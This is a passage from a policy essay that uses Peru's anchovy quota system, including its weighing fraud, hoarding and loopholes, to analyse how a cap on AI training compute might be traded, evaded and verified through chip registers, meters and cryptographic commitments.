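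Nobody has measured *a*, and it could be below 1. Someone who worries mainly about theft, for example, might prefer one well-guarded model to two held by different companies. But a government that caps training compute to delay dangerous new capabilities must think that larger runs are disproportionately risky, or at least that some abilities appear only in larger runs. On that view, trade can undermine part of the cap's purpose by allowing larger runs.

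If algorithms become six times as efficient every year, a training run of fixed size gains as much effective compute in about four and a half months as it would from doubling its operations. A developer that combined two permits could therefore train a model about four and a half months earlier than it could with one permit and better algorithms. With ten permits, it could do so about 15 months earlier. If efficiency only triples each year, the figures are about seven and a half months for two permits and 25 months for ten.

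The market would tend to encourage such deals. Suppose the two developers would each earn $4 billion from a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, but a single model trained with twice as many would earn $10 billion because customers prefer the best one. One developer could buy the other's permit for $5 billion, and each company would be $1 billion better off. Peruvian companies put their quota on their best boats because it saved money, and AI developers would similarly put their permits into their biggest runs, the ones the regulator should worry about most.

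### Ceilings on single runs

The direct remedy is to limit the compute used in each training run as well as the total. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run, a developer that bought a second permit could train two models or run more experiments, but couldn't train one model with twice the compute. Permits would probably sell for less as a result.

The ceiling would have to cover all the compute used to train a model since its training began. Otherwise a developer could use one permit in January, pause, and continue training the same model with another permit in April. After four such rounds, it would have a model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations. Like the total cap, the ceiling would also have to fall as algorithms improved.

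A ceiling should apply to groups of developers too, because several companies could pool their permits for one training run, as Peru's associations do with quotas, without selling any. A regulator could also borrow Peru's rule on shared penalties. If a developer that rented out its permits had to pay part of any fine for how the other company used them, it would have a reason to check that company's safety record first.

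Peru's regional barrier suggests another design. Suppose a regulator sets a total cap of 10²⁷ operations and issues two kinds of permit. Permits for 2 × 10²⁶ operations can be used for runs of any size, and permits for the other 8 × 10²⁶ only for runs of up to 10²⁵. Developers can trade both kinds but can't turn small-run permits into large-run ones. No run can exceed 2 × 10²⁶ operations, however developers trade. The regulator would also know that all runs above 10²⁵ operations combined could use no more than 2 × 10²⁶, which it couldn't know from a ceiling on individual runs alone.

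This would work only if small runs were less dangerous. But a developer might use small runs to find better algorithms, then apply those to its few large runs.

### Hoarding and holding limits

A fishing company gains little by buying quota and leaving it unused, because a rival landing another 5,000 tonnes barely changes the world price of fishmeal. An AI developer might gain a great deal by doing the same with a compute permit. Suppose a new competitor could earn $400 million with a permit for 10²⁶ operations, and its model would take $600 million of profit away from the leading developer. The leader could outbid the newcomer, leave the permit unused and still be better off.

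This kind of hoarding would lower total training compute, which a regulator concerned only with safety might welcome. But it would also protect the leading developer from competition, and the excluded developer might have had a safer way to train models.

Peru's use-it-or-lose-it rule is a poor solution to hoarding of compute permits. A developer that feared losing its permits would use them, perhaps on models it would otherwise not have trained. The regulator could apply the rule only to permits that a developer had bought, so that nobody lost an original allowance by being careful. But permits are interchangeable, so a hoarder would use the bought ones first and leave its original allowance idle.

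A limit on holdings would deal with hoarding more directly. If no developer could control more than 30% of the cap, the leading developer could keep some permits from its rivals but not most of them. The limit would have to count permits that a company rented or controlled through a partner, since a large technology company might own parts of several developers. It wouldn't replace a ceiling on single runs, because a developer with 30% of a 10²⁷-operation cap could still put 3 × 10²⁶ operations into one model.

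### A market with very few buyers

Peru's quota system began with hundreds of owners, yet it has no open market with published prices. A market in permits for frontier training might have five or ten companies, most of them direct competitors.

Such companies would often refuse trades that looked profitable. For example, a permit might be worth $500 million to Birch and $400 million to Aster, two of the invented developers that shared a cap under Peru's formula. In a fishery, they might agree on $450 million. But if Aster would lose $200 million in business to a stronger Birch, it won't sell for less than $600 million. That is more than the permit is worth to Birch, so Aster keeps it even though Birch would use it more efficiently.

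Aster would have less reason to refuse a sale if it were selling all its permits and leaving the business, because it would have no customers to lose. A market with few buyers could therefore have little of the small-scale trading that makes quotas efficient, and more of the buyouts that make the largest training runs larger.

A few large buyers can also act together. In November 2010 the board of Peru's industry association, which represents the largest fishmeal producers, adopted a binding agreement against certain boats. Members promised not to combine their quota, temporarily or permanently, with that of boats whose owners had obtained fishing rights through court orders the board considered improper. Each extra permit threatened to reduce everyone else's share, so the companies' aim was understandable. But an owner with a disputed permit lost many of his most likely partners at once.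 AI companies could shut a newcomer out of a permit market in the same way, and might cite safety as their reason.

A regulator could reduce these problems by running the market itself. Developers would submit sealed bids and offers on fixed dates, and the regulator would match them and reveal who had traded with whom only afterwards. It could reject any trade that broke a holding limit. Sealed bids would also stop rivals from guessing a developer's plans from the permits it was trying to buy.

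It might be simpler to forbid sales between developers and let them return unused permits to the regulator for a fixed payment. A developer that postponed a run for safety reasons would get some money back, and no rival would automatically gain the compute. The regulator could then auction the permits again or cancel them, depending on whether it still thought the total cap was safe.

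## Checking that quota holders keep to their quotas

An owner who uses one boat to fish the quotas of three can easily take more than his share unless someone weighs its catch when it lands. Peru could already do most of this before it introduced individual quotas. Private inspectors have recorded industrial landings since 2004, and the 2008 decree linked their records to each owner's quota.

### From the harbour to the scales

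Before a boat sails, the ministry sends the inspection companies the list of boats that owners have chosen for the season, with each boat's quota. Under the decree, printed in El Peruano, a boat on the list must transmit its position continuously through the ministry's satellite system, SISESAT. The signal gives the time, position, speed and course, so officials can tell whether a boat has entered the coastal strip closed to industrial fishing, but not how much fish is in its hold.

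The catch is weighed at the fishmeal plant. When a boat ties up, its master gives an inspector an estimate of the catch. The plant then moves the fish to a scale that weighs several tonnes at a time, and the inspector records the weight and sends it to the ministry. The decree requires the ministry to keep a public register of the boats on the list and the catch counted against each quota share.

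A scale on land can't weigh fish that a crew has thrown back. According to Kroetz and colleagues, between 5% and 10% of the boats fishing at any time carry observers, who record discards, juveniles and other species. FisheryProgress' *Informe Técnico No. 10* (2025) covers an observer programme set up to meet a sustainability label's requirements. The programme's observers went on 72 trips between May and July 2025, when about 355 boats went out on an average day.

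An owner who exceeds his quota by more than a set tolerance loses three times the excess from his next season's quota. If he lands 100 tonnes too many, he loses 300. The ministry shares 200 of those among the other owners and leaves 100 in the sea to make up for the excess catch. On its own, this rule makes cheating unprofitable only if the ministry catches at least one cheat in three, since an owner risks 300 tonnes to gain 100.

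The decree adds fines, cancelled permits and prison. A court can impose two to five years in prison for fishing over the limit, and three to six for falsifying catch figures or tampering with a scale. The heavier sentence for false figures makes sense because every other penalty depends on accurate figures. But prosecutors can't act until the ministry has sent them a complaint or report.

### Fish that disappeared before the scales

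The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) tested the weighing by comparing masters' estimates of their catches with the weights recorded at the plants. The ministry had refused to release its landings database, so the journalists got records of more than 100,000 landings through sources, covering northern and central ports from 2009 to July 2011. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Peru's vanishing fish*, the two figures differed by more than 10% in 52% of landings, and at least 630,000 tonnes of anchovy went missing between the holds and the plants' scales. That is about 5% of the roughly 12.3 million tonnes officially landed in the region over those five seasons.

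A company that owns both the boat and the plant gains from a low reading of the catch's weight because it uses up less quota, pays a smaller fishing fee and owes less to a crew paid by weight. An independent owner who sells his catch would normally object to a low reading, but he might accept one if the plant paid him privately for the unrecorded fish, since he would also save quota.

The industry association replied that a captain's estimate can't be compared with a weight measured on a scale. Exalmar, a large producer, had discrepancies above 10% in 88% of its landings, which it blamed on visual estimates and the liquid that fish lose on the way to the scale. It also said that 45% of its fish came from independent boat owners, who would sell elsewhere if they thought Exalmar was cheating them.

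The first objection has some merit. Suppose every boat lands 100 tonnes, and half the masters guess 115 while the other half guess 85. Even with perfect scales, anyone who adds up only the shortfalls, where the catch weighed less than declared, would wrongly conclude that 7.5% of the fish were missing. The Center for Public Integrity doesn't say in its account of the method whether ICIJ subtracted the excess from landings that weighed more than declared. However, specialists the journalists consulted thought an honest estimate could be off by about 10%, and random errors wouldn't explain why two companies had large discrepancies in around nine in ten landings when the average was about five in ten.

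There was also direct evidence of tampering. In August 2009 a ministry audit found signs of serious manipulation in 31% of the scales it tested at seven companies. Somebody had changed passwords on the control panels without permission or altered the software that records the weight. The ministry didn't publish the results or tighten computer security. Cerper, which carried out the audit, was also one of the two firms that inspected the weighing, and the fishmeal plants paid both firms.

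Article 33 of the decree requires the plants to pay for the inspections. This saves taxpayers money but leaves an inspection company dependent on the businesses it is supposed to check. One Cerper inspector showed the journalists a logbook entry for a boat that had declared 400 tonnes but whose catch weighed 303. She said her job was only to record the numbers and send them in.

The individual quotas don't seem to have caused the problem, since half the landings sampled at six ports in 2008, when the fleet still fished against a shared limit, had discrepancies above 10%. The quotas didn't solve it either, although the decree had promised stronger control. In 2011 a new fisheries minister complained that some officials were colluding with the inspection firms, that files had gone missing from the ministry, and that inspection reports contained too many mistakes for the ministry to impose fines.

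### The fishmeal yield check

Fishmeal offers a way to test the landings without relying on either the masters or the scales. A plant needs a fairly predictable weight of anchovy to make a tonne of meal, so anyone who knows how much meal the industry produced can estimate how much fish it used:

missing catch = meal produced × (anchovy normally needed per tonne − anchovy reported per tonne)

According to Tveteras and colleagues, making a tonne of fishmeal normally takes 4.4 tonnes of anchovy. The ministry's reports for 2009 implied an average of 4.2 tonnes, and 3.9 in the worst month. At the average ratio, 200,000 tonnes of anchovy were unaccounted for per million tonnes of meal, equal to 4.8% of the recorded landings. In the worst month the gap was 12.8%.

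The fleet officially landed about 5.4 million tonnes in the northern-central region in 2009. If the same 4.8% was missing there, the true catch was about 255,000 tonnes higher. First-season landings would rise from the recorded 3.42 million tonnes to 3.58 million, above the limit of 3.5 million, and the harvest rate would rise from 47% to about 50%. The fleet may therefore have appeared to stay within its limit that season only because the catch was badly weighed.

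All of this depends on the figure of 4.4 tonnes. Center for Public Integrity prints ICIJ's own ratio of fish to meal as "4:3", which must be a slip for 4.3 to 1, since nobody gets three tonnes of meal from four tonnes of fish. A small change in the normal requirement makes a large difference:

| Anchovy normally needed for a tonne of meal | Missing if reports imply 4.2 tonnes | Missing if reports imply 3.9 tonnes |
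|---|---|---|
| 4.4 tonnes | 4.8% of recorded landings | 12.8% |
| 4.3 tonnes | 2.4% | 10.3% |
| 4.2 tonnes | None | 7.7% |

The plants may have needed less fish in 2009, since the slower season brought them fresher anchovy. Peru's landings and fishmeal output for 2022 again give a ratio of 4.2 tonnes of fish per tonne of meal. Either 4.2 is now normal, or the under-reporting has lasted for more than a decade. The 2022 figures don't show which is true, partly because some of the anchovy went to canneries and some of the meal came from other fish.

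The month at 3.9 is harder to dismiss. Tveteras and colleagues think under-reporting is the likely cause, and they point to the independent plants, which were short of fish once the quotas began. The yield check and ICIJ's comparison both suggest that about 5% of the catch was missing, though both are uncertain enough that the match may be partly luck.

False weights also affect the next catch limit, because IMARPE uses data from commercial catches when it estimates the stock.

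### Court permits and recent enforcement

Some boats fished without having qualified for a quota. In 2010 judges granted temporary permits to owners who didn't necessarily meet the conditions, and newspapers reported claims that some of the judges were corrupt. The decree had tried to prevent this by making the ministry a party to every lawsuit over fishing rights. Rulings would be invalid unless the judge had summoned the ministry's lawyers, but the ministry could still lose.

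The ministry responded by publishing the names of the boats, and the association of the largest fishmeal producers committed its members not to buy fish from them. Because those producers dominated the industry, their refusal could shut a boat out of most of the market without another court case.

Enforcement has grown since then. The OECD's *Monitoring, control and surveillance and the fight against illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing* counts 489 inspectors and 117,719 inspections in 2023, across all of the country's fisheries. The inspectors found 1,236 infractions, or about one for every 95 inspections, and seized 3,425 tonnes of fish. The rate could be low because nearly everybody obeys the rules or because inspectors miss most violations. No public audit from the 2020s seems to repeat ICIJ's comparison or test the scales, so it's hard to tell which explanation is right for anchovy.

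Monitoring is expensive. Peru spent about $43 million a year on it from 2020 to 2022, or 44% of its $97 million annual support for fisheries, according to the OECD's *Government support to fisheries in Peru*.

The penalties are weaker than the inspections. The OECD criticises the government for frequently reducing fines and for granting amnesties, which give owners good reason to put off paying. The ministry also still loses cases on procedure. PRODUCE's *Plan anual de supervisión, fiscalización, sanción y control 2025* sets goals of lowering the share of the ministry's penalties that the appeals body annuls and the share that owners successfully appeal. The minister complained of much the same problem in 2011.

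### A register of chips

A regulator checking training compute could start, as Peru does, by listing the equipment. The list would show each advanced AI chip's owner and location, and owners would report every sale. Peru has to watch more than 100 fishmeal plants, but chip production is more concentrated, which makes chips easier to track. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*.

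New chips would be much easier to register than those that companies have already bought, moved or resold. Even a small gap in the register could leave room for a large training run. Suppose factories have sold a million chips and owners declare 970,000 of them. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, the missing 30,000 could carry out a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 96 days. Some of the missing chips will have broken or gone to small users, but a regulator would have to find out how many.

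Location checks on chips would provide some of the information that satellite tracking provides for boats. One method is to send a chip a coded message from a known place and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. The UN board thinks location checks are possible now or will be soon, but warns that a developer could get around them by renting computing capacity in another country.

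The board also describes how cloud companies could act as gatekeepers. A developer would notify its government before a large training run, and the cloud company would confirm the notification before giving the developer access to its chips. The board considers this technically feasible. It would work less well for developers that own their data centres, since the same company would be requesting and granting access.

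Inspectors could then visit the data centres to count chips, examine the cabling and fit seals and cameras. Large data centres are hard to hide, but developers may not always need them. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report from July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to spread one training run over many small sites with little loss of efficiency. If that happens, inspectors will have to cover small data centres too.

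### Measuring operations

Once inspectors know which chips a developer has, they can estimate how many operations the chips performed:

operations = number of chips × operations per second in practice × seconds in use

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and its power meter shows that they were busy for the whole of a 30-day month. The total is about 10²⁵ operations. If the developer has declared 9 × 10²⁴, it has left about a tenth of the work undeclared.

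This check works like the fishmeal yield check and has the same weakness. A chip's actual speed depends on the program it runs, and inefficient code can keep it drawing power while it waits for data. If the actual speed could be from 3.5 × 10¹⁴ to 4.5 × 10¹⁴, the monthly total could be from 9.1 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵, which puts the developer's figure only just outside the range. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists as an unsolved problem how to better estimate the work a given cluster should do and the power that work should take.

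A regulator could use ordinary equipment to work out a useful upper limit on how much computing a developer has done, because chips can't perform more operations than their speed allows and can't run without electricity. If the quota capped all of a developer's computing, not just training, the regulator wouldn't have to know much else.

### Showing what the operations were for

A cap on training is harder to enforce because a chip performs the same kind of arithmetic in training and in inference. When a model answers a question, the chips multiply the input by the model's weights. In training they do this too, then perform roughly twice as many further operations to work out how to change the weights. A power meter shows that the chips were busy in both cases. According to the UN board, meters that track energy and the traffic between chips can't show what the computation was.

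Network traffic between chips gives some clues about whether they are being used for training or inference. Chips that are training one large model have to exchange updates constantly across the whole cluster, whereas a small group of chips can answer a customer's question without the rest. But reinforcement learning blurs the line between the two, since a model's attempts at its tasks are inference and the developer then trains it on the results. A company could therefore truthfully record an operation as inference and later use its output for training.

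The inspector also has to show that a developer did no undeclared training, which requires accounting for everything the chips did. Evidence of one training run would be enough to show that the developer had trained a model.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into several jobs. Inspectors must confirm that the work a developer declares took place and followed the rules. They must also confirm that the declared data centres did no other work and that there are no hidden data centres.

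To let an inspector check a training run, a developer saves its model, data and code at regular points and gives the inspector a *cryptographic commitment* for each saved file, which is a short string of characters calculated from the file. The string reveals nothing about the file's contents, but it won't match if the developer later substitutes a different file. The inspector chooses some stretches of the run at random, repeats them on trusted computers and checks that the results match the developer's. If 5% of the stretches were false, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one.

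Repeating the work exactly is difficult because small differences in the order of calculations can change the results. Baker and colleagues also say that researchers still need tests to detect data and code designed to fool this kind of check. Even a perfect match would prove only that the declared run was genuine, so inspectors would still depend on the total from the meters for the rest of the chips' time.

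A regulator could make checking easier by counting every operation in a large data centre as training unless the developer showed otherwise. A developer that had served customers with a fixed model could commit to that model and let inspectors repeat a sample of its answers. This would take honest companies some effort, but they have the evidence that the inspector lacks.

### What is ready and what is not

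Baker and colleagues describe six approaches, each of which is meant to provide evidence even if the others fail:

| Approach | How it would work | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip keeps a protected record of what it ran | Some features on sale; stronger ones need new designs | Users must trust the chip's maker |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips, to compare with the declared work | Needs development | Analysts can't yet rule out other work from this data |
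| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices check that the declared work adds up | Needs development | Requires separate, trusted computers to repeat samples |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Little preparation needed | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Little preparation needed | Some people lie well |
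| National intelligence | Agencies look for hidden sites and false declarations | Already familiar to governments | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

*Confidential computing*, a feature already on sale, lets two parties agree on a program and run it on private data. A regulator could test a model this way without seeing its weights, and the developer wouldn't see the regulator's test questions. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that the technique would withstand everything a hostile government could do.

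The forecasts for the rest vary widely. Harack and colleagues think that devices outside the chip might take only several months of focused work to design, build and install, while new features inside chips would take several years. They judge that in 2025 governments couldn't have verified rules about computing in data centres, but that they could after five years of serious effort. The UN board cites experts whose estimates for developing hardware that rival states would trust range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Baker and colleagues give no date in their summary, but warn that people will probably be able to get round the chip-based and device-based approaches until these have had much more research and testing.

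The estimate of several months is probably too optimistic for a working system. A company might build a network tap in that time, but somebody would still have to show that its data could distinguish a declared training run from a forbidden one. Harack and colleagues themselves say that the cost and time needed to use such devices on a large scale are unknown.

Their five years also start only when governments make a serious effort, so the date gets no closer until then. As of 2026, no government caps total training compute, and nobody runs the whole chain of checks. Regulators have meters, cloud bills, satellite images and the security features in some chips. Outsiders who look inside a leading developer still do so with its permission, as METR did at Anthropic in October.

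A country regulating only its own companies could start sooner. The Oxford report assumes that rival governments are trying to deceive each other and that even military and intelligence uses of AI may need checking. A domestic regulator can demand records, send inspectors without notice and prosecute managers who lie. Peru relied on powers like these, and a compute regulator could use them while engineers worked on better devices.

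### The dock and the data centre

Anchovy quotas are much easier to check than training-compute quotas would be, because the catch has to come ashore, where someone can weigh it. A training run produces a file that its owner can send abroad in minutes, and the most detailed record of the run is the developer's own logs.

A fishing fleet is harder to watch than a large data centre. Hundreds of boats move around a long coast and deliver to dozens of ports, sometimes at night. Data centres stay in one place, take months or years to build and need a large supply of electricity.

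Peru's experience also shows that weights can be falsified even when the product is physical. The fish were landed in full view, yet someone had altered the software in many of the scales. A meter in a data centre would be just as vulnerable if its owner could reach the controls. Baker and colleagues propose using sealed equipment that both sides have examined beforehand, a precaution that would also have been sensible for the fishmeal plants.

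A model's test scores might provide a rough check on the compute its developer declares, as a plant's fishmeal output does on the anchovy it processes. If models normally need 4 × 10²⁵ operations to reach a certain score and a developer reaches it after declaring 10²⁵, the developer may have hidden three-quarters of its training compute, or it may have found a better method. The check is less precise for compute because plants' fishmeal yields change by only a few per cent, while estimates of algorithmic progress range from about twofold to sixfold a year. A mismatch could therefore justify an investigation, but it couldn't prove that the developer had under-reported.

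A compute regulator would probably need to measure quota use more accurately than Peru did. If boats hide 5% of their landings, the stock loses 5% more fish than it should, which a cautious catch limit can allow for. If developers hid 5% of a 10²⁷-operation cap, they would have 5 × 10²⁵ hidden operations. These might do little harm if spread over thousands of small experiments, but a single run of that size could produce a powerful model, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train.

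Insiders could help a regulator detect underreporting. ICIJ discovered underreported catches in Peru because people with access to the landings database passed on the records, and fishermen and inspectors talked. Peruvian crews have an interest in accurate scales because they earn less when the plant records a smaller catch. Employees who own shares in an AI company instead benefit if it underreports its compute, so a regulator might have to pay them for reporting violations as well as protect them from dismissal.

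The simplest lesson from Peru is that companies can pay for inspections, but the money should go to the regulator, which would choose the inspectors and move them between sites. Inspectors could then report a bad reading without putting their firm's contract at risk. The regulator could also publish each developer's total and let independent researchers study the detailed records under secrecy rules. Peru's ministry kept its landings database closed, so outsiders had to obtain it through sources before they could find the discrepancies.

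The timing of checks also matters more for compute than for fishing. Under Peru's penalty rule, a developer that exceeded its allowance by 10²⁵ operations would lose 3 × 10²⁵ from the next year's allowance, but it would still have the model. To prevent that, inspectors would have to check the developer's total during a training run and have the power to stop the run.

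## Activity outside the quota system

Peru's vessel quotas apply only to the industrial fleet. Small boats catch the same anchovy without individual quotas, and Chilean boats fish the southern stock. The reform also did not address air pollution from fishmeal plants.

### Small boats and illegal fishmeal

Peruvian law classifies anchovy boats by the size of their holds. An artisanal boat holds up to 10 cubic metres, a small-scale boat up to 32.6, and anything bigger is industrial. The two smaller classes may catch anchovy only for people to eat. Kroetz and colleagues describe their fishery as essentially open access, and say that the government had no system for checking where their catch went.

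Young and Lankester reported in 2013 that the small boats' catch had been rising steadily and had no limit. Much of it probably went to fishmeal, which pays better. *Peru / Artisanal Fisheries*, by ICSF, an organisation that supports fishworkers, blames legal loopholes and lax enforcement for the growing amounts that "artisanal" boats were landing for fishmeal. Fishmeal plants multiplied in the towns where these boats land their catch, according to *Producción ilegal de harina de pescado en Perú* (Grillo, Gozzer and colleagues, 2018), a report for the conservation group Oceana.

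Estimates of how much anchoveta goes into illegal fishmeal vary widely. Oceana's *Around 150 thousand tons of anchoveta are used for illegal fishmeal production* gives a figure for fresh fish. Mongabay's *Black market anchovies report details Peru's illegal fish meal industry* (2020) cites a consultancy's estimate of 90,000 tonnes of illegal meal a year, worth $130 million. It also reports that Peru exported an average of 867,000 tonnes of fishmeal a year between 2012 and 2016 but officially produced only 800,000. The table converts these figures at 4.4 tonnes of anchovy per tonne of meal.

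| Basis of the estimate | Illegal or unrecorded meal (tonnes a year) | Anchovy (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Oceana | 34,000 | 150,000 |
| Exports minus official production | 67,000 | 295,000 |
| Consultancy cited by Mongabay | 90,000 | 396,000 |

Peru landed 4.1 million tonnes of anchovy in 2022, so these amounts are equivalent to 4% to 10% of a year's catch. The higher figures may be overestimates, because some unrecorded meal comes from cannery waste. The export gap could also include meal from under-reported industrial landings. Juan Carlos Sueiro, Oceana's fisheries director in Peru, told Mongabay that the volume is small compared with the stock but distorts the data that scientists use to manage it.

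The small-boat fleet has kept growing. The OECD cites surveys that counted 9,667 artisanal boats in 2004, 17,920 in 2015 and 23,138 in 2022. Total hold capacity more than doubled between 2015 and 2022. Many of these boats catch squid and other species, so the numbers don't measure pressure on anchovy, but they show how little control the government has over the fleet. Almost 5,000 of the boats in the 2022 survey weren't on the official register.

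Peru banned the construction of new small-scale boats in 2012. In 2018 it made unauthorized boatbuilding a crime and let officials confiscate the boats. Clandestine shipyards kept operating. Regional governments share responsibility for inspecting small boats, and the OECD's *Monitoring, control and surveillance* finds that they often lack the capacity.

In June 2026 the ministry, PRODUCE, published draft rules meant to ensure that anchovy caught for food reaches people (Peláez 2026, *Produce propone nuevo reglamento para ordenar la pesca de anchoveta*). The existing rules may contribute to the shortage of anchovy in Peruvian markets. In a study described in Oceana's *This Little Fish Could Help Fix Child Malnutrition in Peru*, the scientist Patricia Majluf and colleagues blame the shortage on the legal split between the fleets. The industrial fleet has to send its catch to the fishmeal plants,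 and the small boats may sell only for food, but an illegal buyer nearby pays them more. Majluf had to abandon a campaign to get Peruvians to eat anchovy because she couldn't find any in the shops.

### Small training runs and inference

A training cap that exempts small runs would similarly leave some activity unregulated. Suppose the cap is 10²⁷ operations a year and covers only runs above 10²⁶. A developer could train 20 models with 9 × 10²⁵ operations each without using any of its quota, although the total would be nearly twice the cap. This threshold would have exempted most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

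Small runs matter less if danger comes mainly from the largest models. But a developer can train a small model on a large model's answers, a method called *distillation*, and get more capability than the small run would otherwise produce. Better algorithms also let exempt runs produce more capable models every year. By contrast, a small boat's hold limits how much it can carry, however good its equipment is.

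A training cap would also leave inference unrestricted, so a developer could still get better results from an existing model by letting it work longer on each problem, or by running it many times and keeping the best answer. If a model solves a type of problem in 10% of its attempts, 22 independent attempts give it a 90% chance of at least one correct solution. Repeated attempts work best when answers are easy to check, as with a computer program that either passes or fails its tests.

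If a cap forced a developer to give up 5 × 10²⁶ operations of training, the same chips could produce about 625 billion answers at 8 × 10¹⁴ operations each, enough to attempt 625 million problems a thousand times each. Most of the capacity would probably go to ordinary customers, but the developer could use some of it for AI research or to generate data for training its next model. The cap would then move part of the work from training to inference without reducing the total.

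### The anchovy shared with Chile

In the southern fishery, Peru can't be sure of benefiting from its own restraint. Suppose that leaving a tonne of anchovy in the sea allows an extra catch of 1.3 tonnes next year. If Peru had the stock to itself, it would gain 0.3 tonnes by waiting. If Chilean boats took half of the extra catch, Peru would get only 0.65 tonnes and lose by waiting. Chile faces the same calculation, so both countries may overfish even though both would be better off if they both held back.

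This is why Peru's government was reluctant to restrict fishing in the south. It set the limits there so high that the fleet rarely came near them. The figures below combine Kroetz and colleagues' data on landings by steel and wooden boats.

| Southern season | Limit (tonnes) | Landings (tonnes) | Share of limit landed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, second | 500,000 | 330,000 | 66% |
| 2010, first | 400,000 | 243,000 | 61% |
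| 2010, second | 450,000 | 3,000 | 1% |
| 2011, first | 400,000 | 393,000 | 98% |
| 2011, second | 400,000 | 285,000 | 71% |
| 2012, first | 400,000 | 328,000 | 82% |
| 2012, second | 307,000 | 28,000 | 9% |
| 2013, first | 400,000 | 227,000 | 57% |
| 2013, second | 430,000 | 348,000 | 81% |

The fleet landed 59% of the combined limit over the nine seasons. Only in the first season of 2011 did the limit restrict it.

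The southern limit is so loose that a share of it doesn't guarantee its owner any fish, so Kroetz and colleagues expect the race to continue there. The southern season didn't lengthen as the northern one did, but that is weak evidence of a race. Hansman and colleagues point out that southern boats could fish all year before 2009, and that the reform introduced closed seasons as well as quotas. Days of fishmeal production fell by nearly half in the south, but the closed seasons might have reduced them even if owners had stopped racing.

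Peru and Chile still set their own limits. Peru's limit for July to December 2026 is 251,000 tonnes, according to Gestión's *Pesca de anchoveta en el sur se reanudará* (2026). Chile's fisheries agency, Subpesca, set a limit of 399,574 tonnes for all of 2026 on the country's northern coast, from the Peruvian border down to the Coquimbo region.

### Developers outside a compute agreement

A government that capped its own developers while foreign rivals were uncapped would face the same pressure. It might respond as Peru did in the south, with a cap too loose to restrict anyone. Such a cap could look like a success because every developer would comply. A better test than compliance would be whether developers were using nearly all of their permits and paying a significant price for extra ones.

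A strict cap on the members of an agreement would leave outsiders with a growing share of the world's training compute. Suppose outsiders have 15% of it and members cut their own use by half. The members go from 85 units to 42.5, and the outsiders' share rises to 26%. If the outsiders then double their compute every year, they overtake the members in about a year and a half.

China is the most important country that might stay outside the quota system, and it seems to be far behind the United States in computing power. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares two sites rather than two countries, and Chinese developers can rent chips abroad. But the gap suggests that China would struggle to replace all the training that American developers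 gave up.

The gap between models is much smaller. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compares the best public models with the best *open-weight* ones, whose weights anyone can download. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind. In October Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

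These figures make a unilateral cap look risky. If American developers stopped improving their models, Chinese developers would catch up in three to seven months at their current pace. That pace might slow, since part of it may come from learning from the American models. Leading developers also have stronger models that they haven't released, so the true gap is probably wider. Even so, a large disadvantage in compute has set Chinese developers back only a short time, which casts doubt on how much a cap on compute alone would achieve.

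Open weights create another difficulty, because a company in a country with a training cap can download a foreign model and use it without doing any training. Fish are different, since one caught by a Chilean boat is no longer available to a Peruvian one. The government would have to restrict which models its companies run as well as what they train, or accept that the most careless developer abroad partly determines which models are available at home.

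### Longer seasons and pollution

Fishmeal plants release smoke, gases and fine particles as they cook and dry the fish. Hansman and colleagues compared changes in health near the plants with changes elsewhere, and linked the plants' longer seasons to 55,000 additional respiratory hospital admissions a year.

The study used monthly records from public hospitals and treated hospitals within 20 kilometres of a plant as exposed. For household surveys, which gave more precise locations, it used a radius of five kilometres. It compared the change from 2008, the last year before the quotas, to 2009 near the plants with the change elsewhere. Any change that affected the whole country equally would cancel out, so the extra change near the plants is the estimate of the reform's effect.

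| Outcome near the plants, relative to elsewhere | Change |
|---|---|
| Hospital admissions for respiratory illness | +7.2% |
| Adults reporting a recent health problem | more than +10% |
| Adults' medical spending | +23.9% |
| Children with a recent cough, fever or diarrhoea | +40% |

Health trends were similar in both groups of places before the reform, which supports the comparison. Hansman and colleagues also found no significant change in overall employment or income that could explain the results. Fishing and fishmeal workers made up only 2% of the working adults in their sample.

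The average person in the sample lived through 26 more days of production a year, an increase of 53%, although total production fell slightly. Production days almost doubled in the north-central region, where the damage to health was concentrated, and fell in the south. There was some sign that the harm was greater around ports with efficient plants, which had extended their production the most.

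A further test compared seasons in which total production near a hospital was the same but was spread over different numbers of days. Each additional day was associated with about 2.4 more admissions per hospital, nearly 0.5 of them respiratory. Multiplying the respiratory figure by 26 days gives about 12.5 admissions, close to the estimated effect of the reform.

The evidence for the link to longer production is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence on air pollution is weaker. Peru measured air quality regularly only around Lima, where a 50% rise in monthly fishmeal production was associated with only about a 1% rise in particle levels. Lima has many other sources of pollution, so the effect in a small port could be much larger. The explanation also requires that many days of moderate pollution do more harm than a few days of heavy pollution. Hansman and colleagues consider this plausible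 but acknowledge that researchers haven't established it directly.

The estimated health cost is between $174 million and $343 million a year, based mostly on assigning a money value to years of healthy life. The industry's profits rose by about $219 million in the first year, so the reform's benefit to the companies was similar in size to its cost to their neighbours. The health estimate leaves out deaths and illnesses other than respiratory ones. The profit estimate probably includes some money from one-off sales of surplus plant, and it doesn't separate the effect of the quotas from other changes that year.

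The decree had promised less pollution, but Hansman and colleagues searched press coverage of the debate before the reform and found no mention of the plants' effect on health. Residents had no quota and no seat on the board of the crews' fund, so nobody represented them in the deal.

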